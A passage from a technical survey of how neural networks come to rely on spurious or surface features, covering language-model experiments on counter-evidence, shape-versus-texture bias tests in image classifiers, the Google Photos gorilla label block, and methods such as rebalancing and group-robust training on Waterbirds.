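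This is a concern for ordinary fine-tuning data, which contains little counter-evidence. In the grammar experiments, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 all passed the F-score threshold on all 20 datasets at some level of counter-evidence. But the tests left out sentences with only the target feature, which the researchers found hard to write, so a model could have passed by requiring both features.

The correlations also don't show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Lovering and colleagues use "feature use" to mean only that a model's predictions are consistent with the feature. They suggest testing for causation by making a feature easier to extract through an intermediate round of training, then running the competition again. Researchers could also remove a feature from the representations by concept ablation.

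### How pretraining changes the necessary dose

Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining. They trained twelve versions of RoBERTa from scratch, three on each of four datasets ranging from 1 million to 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version, whose pretraining data they estimate at about 30 billion words.

The 20 tasks paired four grammatical features with five surface features. In one task, the target feature was whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the spurious feature was whether the sentence contained "the". Each training set held 10,000 sentences, of which 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 1% were counter-evidence. The test sentences came from different templates, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising sentence patterns. The counter-evidence also included sentences with the target feature alone, which closes the loophole in the simpler design.

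Before making two features compete, the researchers checked that each model could learn each feature on its own. Most could, even after little pretraining, though models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the grammatical features. When the features competed, models needed far more pretraining before they began to generalise by the grammatical ones.

| Words in pretraining | Dose at which the grammatical feature began to win |
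|---|---|
| 1 million | Above 1%, if at all |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already winning in some tasks at 0% |

In one task, the target feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the spurious surface feature was title case, with each word capitalized. The public RoBERTa needed 10 sentences of counter-evidence out of 10,000 to favor the target feature, while the versions pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. Without counter-evidence, even the public model used the surface feature much of the time. The models rarely favored sentence length over the target feature, but they often favored title case.

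The amount of text is probably not the whole explanation. The public model was also trained on news and web pages, while the researchers' models were trained only on Wikipedia and books, and some of those trained on little data were smaller. Still, the trend also appears among the researchers' models. Pretraining can thus reduce a bias towards surface features as well as create one, even long after the model has learned to represent the better feature.

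### Training with rewards

Developers often train assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a response and receives a reward instead of a correct label. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the competition between features in this setting with GPT-2. The model continued film reviews, and a second network scored how positive the result was. Positive text earned a high reward if the target feature was present in the prompt, and negative text earned one if it was absent. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

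Without counter-evidence, models scored higher on prompts that separated the two features when the target feature was relatively easy to extract. They needed more counter-evidence when it was harder to extract. On prompts with only the spurious feature, models needed no counter-evidence for the easiest task, but 1%, 5% and 50% for three harder ones.

On prompts with only the target feature, performance on the rating task improved as the dose rose, but performance on most of the harder tasks did not. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response to each combination of features it had seen, rather than learning which feature mattered. In the hardest task, a high dose also sharply reduced the reward on prompts with both features. The researchers attribute this drop to the model having learned to write negative text every time. As in the 1,000-sentence example,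 counter-evidence had made the target so rare that the model could ignore it and still earn a fairly high reward.

The results support the earlier finding that both extractability and counter-evidence affect which feature the model relies on, but only under favourable conditions. The researchers left out runs in which training failed to produce high rewards on prompts with neither feature, and they tested one pair of features at a time.

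### Why some features are easier to use

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) asked what makes a feature easy for a network to use. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. A shortcut is a highly available feature that is less predictive than the "core" feature that should decide the label.

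To vary the two independently, they generated a pair of numbers for each example, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, and combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

The vectors w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c set how large each feature is in the input. Because the two features were correlated and each predicted the class imperfectly, even an ideal classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured shortcut bias as how much more a network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would.

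Linear networks had almost no bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce one. When the features differed enough in size, nonlinear networks relied on a shortcut even when the core feature was right more often, and deeper networks relied on it more. This is compatible with the linear theory's heavy penalty on unused features, because these networks started from random rather than pretrained weights and saw many examples where the features disagreed.

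Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for very wide nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. The output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size in the input and μ is its average distance from the boundary between the classes. If the core feature predicts the class correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, their values of μ are about 1.28 and 1.04, so the output is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is more than about 1.24 times as large as the core feature. The derivation relies on several approximations, so that figure illustrates the trade-off and is not a threshold for real models.

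The effect also appeared in images. A ResNet-18 classified pictures of a circle and a square by the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on bird photographs whose backgrounds suggested the wrong label. This may help explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, or on texture over shape. Most of these networks were trained from scratch, but background changes had similar effects in pretrained classifiers. Developers may therefore be able to make a classifier rely less on a misleading cue by making the cue less prominent, without collecting examples in which it fails.

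### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A model that has stopped using a feature may no longer compute it, or may still compute it with no effect on the answer. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) investigated which of these happens in small models whose pretraining they controlled.

In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained a transformer on several kinds of task, including counting letters in strings. The letter to count was always most often a, and they varied how often it was b. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b's. In some fine-tuning sets, every string had one more b than it had a's, so the model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one. The researchers call this kind of small adjustment on top of an old ability a "wrapper".

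When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining involved b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When b was more common, the model usually avoided the shortcut, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings. This agrees with the extractability results, since more pretraining on the target feature made the model more likely to use it.

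To look for the old ability, the researchers trained probes on each layer and found that in most settings the number of a's was still about as easy to decode as before fine-tuning. They also pruned the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability to count b's. Since so few neurons could hardly contain the whole procedure for counting a's, most of it must have survived elsewhere in the network.

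Finally, they fine-tuned the model back on the original task. It counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if b had been rare. A comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only with a larger learning rate. Recovery was therefore always faster than new learning, though not by much when b had been rare.

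Deeper changes occurred only when the learning rate was a tenth of the one used in pretraining, not a hundredth. Even then they required a further condition, which differed between experiments. In the trained counting models, the number of a's became harder to decode only if b had been rare in pretraining. In transformers whose weights the researchers had compiled directly from a program, attention moved away from the a's only if the fine-tuning data did not contain the fixed relation between a's and b's. This is expected from the work on counter-evidence, because as long as "count the a's and add one" gives the right answer, training doesn't push the model to replace the old computation. The effect of b's rarity is harder to explain. Perhaps a model with almost no ability to count b's had to build that ability out of the weights it used for a's.

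The counting experiment is a fairly mild test of forgetting, because the fine-tuning data never penalised the ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues ran a harder test on language models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, using three procedures and two learning rates, and then trained them to write twists again.

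One fine-tuning recipe reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining. But after 300 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned models reached 69% or 81%, depending on the learning rate, while the comparison model reached only 44%, rising to 81% by 3,000 steps. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept something that helped them relearn, though it no longer showed in their stories.

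This is evidence that a correction may be easy to reverse, but not that it will fade by itself. The researchers warn that fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety measure, but in their experiments they retrained the models on data for which the old ability was directly useful. Counting letters and writing twists are abilities, not categories, so the results apply to a misclassified lizard only by analogy.

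### Evidence from larger models

BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 date from 2018 or 2019, and modern assistants are far larger and have had much more pretraining. If the trend in RoBERTa continues, modern assistants should need less counter-evidence to use an abstract feature that pretraining has made familiar, but the amounts measured in the older models can't be applied to them.

There is more recent evidence on a separate question, whether pretrained structure survives. Jain and colleagues cite Kotha et al. (2023) and Prakash et al. (2024) as further support for the view that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2026) compared the weights of language models before and after post-training. Their main example was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematical model with 1.5 billion weights, which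 they compared with one version trained to follow instructions and another trained on long chains of reasoning.

They applied the singular value decomposition to each weight matrix, which writes it as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V and U are input and output directions, and Σ holds the strength of the connection between each pair. After post-training, the matrices were approximately

W′ ≈ α (UQ) Σ (VQ)ᵀ

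where α is a single number and Q is a rotation. Post-training had multiplied the main strengths by nearly the same factor throughout the network, except in one type of attention matrix in the reasoning model. It had also rotated the input and output directions together. Some rotation or reflection connects any two complete sets of perpendicular directions in the same space, so the informative result is that nearly the same Q appears on both sides. As a comparison, He and Cao looked at a model with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and its strengths did not differ by a uniform factor.

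He and Cao conclude that post-training reorganises structure from pretraining and depends on the abilities already there. This is compatible with wrappers but does not test for them, because they examined the weights without tracking any particular feature or category. A rotation can change which inputs produce similar outputs, so two models could follow the same equation even if post-training had moved the lizard away from the leaf in only one of them.

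## Testing whether image models classify by shape or texture

Photographs already contain competing features, which researchers added themselves in the experiments with sentences. An elephant's outline and wrinkled skin are both distinctive, so a network can learn to label elephants by either one. In 2018, researchers reported that standard image classifiers rely mainly on texture, while people rely on shape, and that retraining can make the networks rely mainly on shape too. Later tests cast doubt on whether the networks ever relied so heavily on texture, and suggest that the retraining changed less than it seemed to.

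### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They first removed most of the texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but that might only be because the networks hadn't been trained on such pictures.

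The researchers therefore made images whose shape and texture belong to different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to fill a cat's outline with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, gave this image the top label "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%. The full test has 1,280 such images in 16 everyday categories, made from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly.

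An answer counts as a shape decision if it names the category of the outline, and as a texture decision if it names the category of the surface. The shape-bias score is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of shape and texture decisions. Answers that match neither category drop out. If a network gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 480 others, its score is 200/800, or 25%.

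People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

### Training on repainted photographs

To test whether the training data caused this preference, Geirhos and his co-authors repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survived, but the textures no longer indicated the category. Texture still varied from image to image, so training could penalise a network for relying on it.

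The researchers started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs, which makes this a test of overriding a pretrained bias. After 60 passes through the repainted images, its shape-bias score rose from 22% to 81%. The researchers made the test images with a different style-transfer method from the one used for the training images, so the network couldn't have succeeded by adapting to the quirks of one method.

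Retraining changed the network's accuracy as well as its preference. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 16.4% of the repainted images before retraining and 79.0% afterwards. On ordinary photographs, the figure fell from 92.9% to 82.6%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones avoided this loss and gave slightly better first-guess accuracy than ordinary training (76.7% against 76.1%). But texture is informative again in ordinary photographs, so this gain is not evidence that the final network still preferred shape.

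A further experiment tested whether repainted images could still be classified from small patches. It used BagNets, networks that can't combine patches into a larger layout. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones, even after training on repainted images. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure for repainted images was 48.9%. Many repainted images therefore contain small pieces that give away the category, and training on them wouldn't discourage a network from using those pieces.

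### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict images favoured texture over shape. Style transfer copied colours and fragments of outline along with the texture. It also covered the background as well as the object, so the texture category took up more of the image. The people in the original experiment may also have been pushed towards shape, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette.

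Burgert and his co-authors also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. Suppose a network gives a category three points for matching shape and four for matching texture, then picks the category with the most points, provided it has at least two. On the cat with elephant skin, "elephant" beats "cat" by four to three. Texture wins on every such image, so the network's shape-bias score is 0%. But the network doesn't rely on texture, because it would still recognize an ordinary cat from the three points for shape alone.

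The researchers measured reliance on each cue by degrading one cue at a time and recording the remaining accuracy. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people took a matching test, this time choosing from written category names.

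| Accuracy kept after disrupting: | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. The same architecture did far better on shuffled images with stronger data augmentation, more regularisation and longer training, so the architecture does not determine this weakness. CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, came closest to people. These results call for some caution because modern training often hides or cuts out parts of images, which may directly prepare a network for shuffled ones.

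The table compares cues that were not reduced equally. By the researchers' measurements, the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of an image's edge structure, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of its texture. A larger drop in accuracy after shuffling could therefore be partly due to shuffling removing more of its target cue. Comparing networks with people on the same images avoids this problem. In that comparison, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost 2%. The network may not be biased towards texture in the original sense, but it still depended on texture more than people did.

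The two studies also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted a surface filled with repeated bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of a single bottle as local shape. Both experiments show networks using small recognisable pieces, and some of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call those pieces texture or shape.

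The pattern changed with the subject of the images. The researchers trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets. The medical classifiers generally depended more on colour, except the one for chest X-rays, which are greyscale. The satellite classifiers depended more on texture and colour and less on local shape, which suits categories such as fields and residential areas.

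### Rearranging the same patches

A stricter test is whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts when the parts alone give no help. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one animal or object in one order and a different one in another. The same patches might make a wolf or an elephant, so only their layout distinguishes the two pictures.

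The configural shape score is the share of pairs for which a network classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would score about 1.2% (1 pair in 81). BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that clues at the joins between patches aren't enough to solve the task.

Networks trained on stylised images had much higher shape-bias scores than networks trained without them, but hardly better configural scores. This fits the BagNet result on repainted photographs. Stylised training removes texture as a cue but leaves local pieces of shape reliable, so a network can give more shape answers without learning how the pieces fit together.

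The standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ordinary labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of similar size trained on images with text, scored 77.8%. The two transformers had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%). Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could draw on each other in the middle layers of DINOv2, another high-scoring transformer. Its score fell sharply when each patch could use only its nearest neighbours, but barely changed when each could use everything except those neighbours.

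A low configural score may understate a network's ability, because the network must get both pictures right. If errors on the two pictures were independent, ResNet-50's score of 16.7% would correspond to about 41% accuracy on single pictures. The pictures are also artificial paintings in black on grey, so some failures may come from the unfamiliar style.

### Scoring shape and texture separately

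In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often couldn't tell what the original cue-conflict images were meant to show. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their labels scored only 0.29 for texture, compared with 0.73 for shape.

Kim and colleagues also show how much the score depends on which answers a network may give. When they allowed all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the convolutional networks they tested named the shape in 4% of cases, the texture in 21%, and neither in the rest. When they allowed only the test's own categories, the figures rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Dividing the average for shape by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, with the same networks and images.

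A ratio also hides how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The researchers' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, therefore presents shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For each cue, it computes

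sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct category in the network's full ranking for image i. If the correct category comes first, second and fourth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

On REFINED-BIAS, the standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. The two numbers measure different things, since REFINED-BIAS never makes shape and texture compete within an image. The 0.49 also depends on which categories the researchers chose and on whether the shape images are as easy to classify as the texture images. Across the convolutional networks they tested, the first guess was correct for 46% of shape images and 63% of texture images.

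The researchers then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in their training. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny misleading changes, significantly raised shape preference on the cue-conflict test but not on their own test. It also didn't increase sensitivity to either cue. Doshi and colleagues found much the same with their anagrams. Stronger adversarial training raised the shape-bias score but left the configural score unchanged. Training that mixed or masked images raised sensitivity to both shape and texture, a change that a single ratio can't show.

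Kim and colleagues validate their test partly by checking that shape-focused training has the effect they expected, which is somewhat circular. The cue-conflict test detected no significant effect from shape-focused augmentation, but only three of the models tested used it, so this is weak evidence against the test.

### Changing the training signal or the architecture

Like stylised images, guidance from a language model can shift the balance towards shape. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, added information from a frozen language model while training an image classifier. One version penalised mismatches between how similar images were to each other and how similar the written descriptions of their categories were. AligNet applies a related idea to human similarity judgements. Another version passed the image features through part of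 the language model before the readout.

With both versions, answers on cue-conflict images followed shape much more often. The version that matched the descriptions also raised accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6% on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset based on ImageNet, and from 10.6% to 15.0% on artistic pictures. The other version raised accuracy less, to 60.0% and 12.1%.

The meaning of the descriptions may not have caused all of this. On a set of faces with a misleading hair-colour cue, correct descriptions raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%, but descriptions assigned to the wrong categories still raised it to 68.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such mismatched descriptions reduced accuracy below the baseline. Gowda and colleagues didn't test mismatched descriptions on the cue-conflict images.

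Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, changed the architecture of a pretrained network, kept its convolutional weights frozen and trained only a new readout. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in a small neighbourhood, and they spaced the points of each neighbourhood further apart so that it covered a wider area. For comparison, they tested a network from earlier work that had been trained on ImageNet with more widely spaced filters.

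| First-guess accuracy on: | Standard network | Wider pooling, frozen weights | Wider filters, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues interpret the loss of 12.8 points on dogs as a result of a stronger shape bias. But they didn't measure shape bias directly, and wider pooling may instead have disrupted the features that the frozen weights were trained to produce. A stronger shape bias also doesn't easily explain the loss on sketches. They recommend wider pooling only for datasets that score above 0.8 on a measure of how little an image changes when its texture is smoothed away. Four of their six datasets score above 0.8, and wider pooling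 helped on two of them and hurt on the other two. The network that was trained with wider filters improved on all four, although it did even worse on dogs.

### Prompts and new categories

Vision-language models take both images and text, so a user can ask them to identify an object by its shape or its texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that such prompts shift the shape-bias score without much effect on accuracy. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, automatically generated prompts increased texture answers more than handwritten prompts did, and increased shape answers about as much. The researchers optimised the generated prompts on the test images, to show that suitable wording exists. They conclude that language alone doesn't fundamentally change which cue a model relies on. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only select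 from information the model already extracts.

These tests use familiar categories. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) instead taught models new categories within a prompt. They might show a model a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then ask what a yellow cube is called. A model that answers "dax" is classifying by shape, and one that answers "fep" is classifying by colour. The examples support both answers, so the model's choice reveals an inductive bias.

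Three 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, generally favoured shape. The preference was usually stronger when the examples were photographs than when they were written descriptions. The models generalised by colour more when a description mentioned colour first, as in "an object that has color red and shape cube", than when it mentioned shape first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first feature mentioned as more important, as a human listener might.

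In one exception, Claude showed a stronger shape preference with text than with images when the models had to pick the odd one out of a set. The bias therefore depended on the model, the task and the format of the examples. These results can't settle the argument about texture bias, because colour is a different cue from texture.

### How a score can change without a change of category

A network's shape-bias score can rise even when the network has learned nothing about shape. Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of ResNet weights from 32 bits per number to as few as 2. This damages the networks and teaches them nothing, but their cue-conflict shape scores rose. On the researchers' own test, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell. The cue-conflict score is the percentage of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, so losing texture answers could in principle raise it a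 lot. A network that gives 20 shape answers and 80 texture answers scores 20%. If it still gives 20 shape answers but only 5 texture answers, it scores 80%.

After stylised training, ResNet-50 could recognise repainted images it had previously failed on. But a network can switch from one cue to another without changing how it classifies ordinary photographs. Most photographs of elephants show both the outline and the skin, so either cue gives the same label. The switch mainly affects images in which shape and texture don't indicate the same category, such as sketches, statues and cats with elephant skin.

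Doshi and colleagues' anagrams offer a way to examine separately whether the similarity structure has changed. They compared the representations of a wolf and an elephant built from the same patches with those of two wolves built from different patches. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained on images and text, the two wolves were closer together by the later layers. In the standard ResNet-50, the wolf stayed closer to the elephant that shared its patches through the last layer. Across the models they tested, those with lower configural scores tended to be more strongly influenced by shared patches at the last layer (a correlation of −0.70). Networks with stylised training have low configural scores, so they probably still group images largely by their patches, despite giving far more shape answers. Comparing the distances in one network before and after stylised training would test this directly.

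## Finding and removing misleading cues in image classifiers

An image classifier can rely on an object's surroundings, such as the lake behind a duck, as well as the object's own shape and texture. It can also confuse two categories because its training data had too few examples of one of them. Both problems have occurred in real systems, and the repairs differ in how much of the network they change.

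### The blocked label in Google Photos

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which labelled the contents of users' pictures to make them searchable. That June the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Google apologised, and one of its executives, Yonatan Zunger, promised longer-term work on choosing more carefully which words the app applied to people and on better recognising dark-skinned faces.

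Google's immediate response was to stop the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. In 2018, Wired magazine tested the app with 40,000 images of animals and found the block still in place, according to a report archived by the AI Incident Database (2018).

Five years later, *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) tested photo apps on a collection of 44 images. Google's app found the cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app missed the same animals. Amazon's returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals at all. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes did not outweigh the risk of harm.

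Blocking a label filters the network's output but leaves the network unchanged. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a person a score of 0.5 for "gorilla" and 0.3 for "person". With "gorilla" blocked, the app may show "person" or nothing, but the network still computes the same scores. The block also prevents the app from labeling real gorillas. To correct the category, Google would have had to change the network so that it distinguished people from gorillas, and then it could have restored the label.

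Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training collection contained too few photographs of Black people. If that was the cause, blocking a word in one app would not remove the cause from other products. Years later, according to a person who then worked at Google, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and Google fixed the problem before release.

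The reporters also tried Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web with a photograph. Lens didn't label gorillas, but it returned pictures of other gorillas, so its representations probably place gorillas near one another. That doesn't show how far they are from photographs of dark-skinned people, which is what mattered in 2015. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple might now be able to make the distinction but not want to risk an error. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has failed to correct the category or has corrected it but doesn't trust the correction.

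The block may still have been a sensible choice. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported it "at least for a while", because people rarely need to find a gorilla and the insult does serious harm.

### Hospital markers and chest drains

In medical images, a classifier can score well by detecting something that has nothing to do with the disease. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites work by Zech and co-authors (2018) in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific metal tokens. Such a token predicts the diagnosis if pneumonia is more common among one hospital's patients, but it becomes useless or misleading when the classifier is used at another hospital.

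A second case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) describe a finding by Oakden-Rayner and co-authors that most of the pneumothorax images in CXR-14, a large public dataset, already show a drain. If the share were 80%, a classifier that only detects drains would find 80% of the cases but miss all the untreated patients, for whom an automatic diagnosis would be most useful.

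### How to find a misleading cue

Researchers noticed the problem with the drain only after they separated the treated patients from the untreated ones. This is a subgroup test, in which the tester sorts images by their correct label and by a suspected cue, then computes accuracy for each combination. The lowest of these accuracies is the worst-group accuracy.

A subgroup test requires someone to suspect the cue and record it for each test image. Former Google employees said the company missed the gorilla error partly because it had not asked enough employees to try the app before release. Accuracy on small groups is also hard to measure. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on a group and the test set has 56 images from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

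Clustering a network's errors requires correct labels but no list of suspected cues. The tester collects the images that the network got wrong, groups those with similar representations, and looks for what each group shares. A cluster full of ducks on grass would suggest that the background misled the network. However, the method can't find a cue that never misleads the network on the test images. If all the test X-rays come from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the metal tokens may cause few errors. The method can also miss a cue if the representation barely encodes the property that the errors share.

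Just Train Twice, a method that Kirichenko and colleagues include in their comparisons, trains one network, treats the training examples it misclassifies as likely members of a neglected group, and gives them more weight when training a second network. It doesn't need group labels for the training data, though its designers did use group labels on a separate validation set to choose its settings.

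An attribution map shows which parts of an image most affect the score for a label. One common method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The tester doesn't need group labels or a suspected cue, but does need to know which parts of the image should matter. A map that highlights a token in the corner of an X-ray is easy to interpret, but one that highlights a face doesn't show whether the network is using the face's shape, its colour or the lighting. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applies a related method to single neurons, mapping where in the image each one responds.

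Counterfactual images test dependence more directly, because the tester changes only the suspected cue and checks whether the answer changes. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, overlaid a yellow circle on ImageNet photographs. The circle shifted an ImageNet classifier's answers towards "tennis ball", and a chain-like pattern shifted them towards "chainlink fence". The tester must already suspect the cue and be able to edit it without changing anything else. Such editing is easy with a circle but much harder with skin tone or the general look of images from one hospital's scanner. Any overlay also covers part of the picture, so a fair test needs a comparison network that never learned the cue.

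### Rebalancing the birds

Most work on removing misleading cues uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which the misleading cue is known to be the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird's type.

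| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four sizes but attach the 56 to landbirds on water. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset.)

Classifying by background alone gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, but every bird in the two small groups wrong. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, and it did better, reaching 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

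The most direct fix is to rebalance the data. A developer can keep all 56 images of waterbirds on land and draw 56 images at random from each of the other groups. The background then carries no information about the label, but only 224 images remain, less than 5% of the original set. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method. Surprisingly few images are enough, probably because the network has already seen many birds in pretraining.

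The alternative is to keep every image and weight the groups equally, so that each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. But a large network can memorise the 56 images of waterbirds on land, and after that the extra weight has no effect. Izmailov and colleagues found that on several datasets the benefit of reweighting faded as training continued, so they had to stop training early to keep it.

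### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training also uses every image but changes what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how badly the network's prediction for an image fits the correct label. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and the sum runs over the images xᵢ in that group and their labels yᵢ.

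Suppose the loss is 0.02 for landbirds on land, 0.05 for waterbirds on water, 0.9 for landbirds on water and 1.6 for waterbirds on land. The average across all images is about 0.08, because the last two groups make up only 240 of the 4,795 images. The group-robust loss is 1.6, the loss of the worst group, so training concentrates on waterbirds on land until they are no longer the worst group. In practice, the algorithm shifts weight between groups gradually.

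This gave disappointing results on its own. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so the worst group's loss provides no further correction. To fix this, Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit by either penalising large weights 10,000 times as heavily as usual or stopping training early.

| Worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds images | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
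|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
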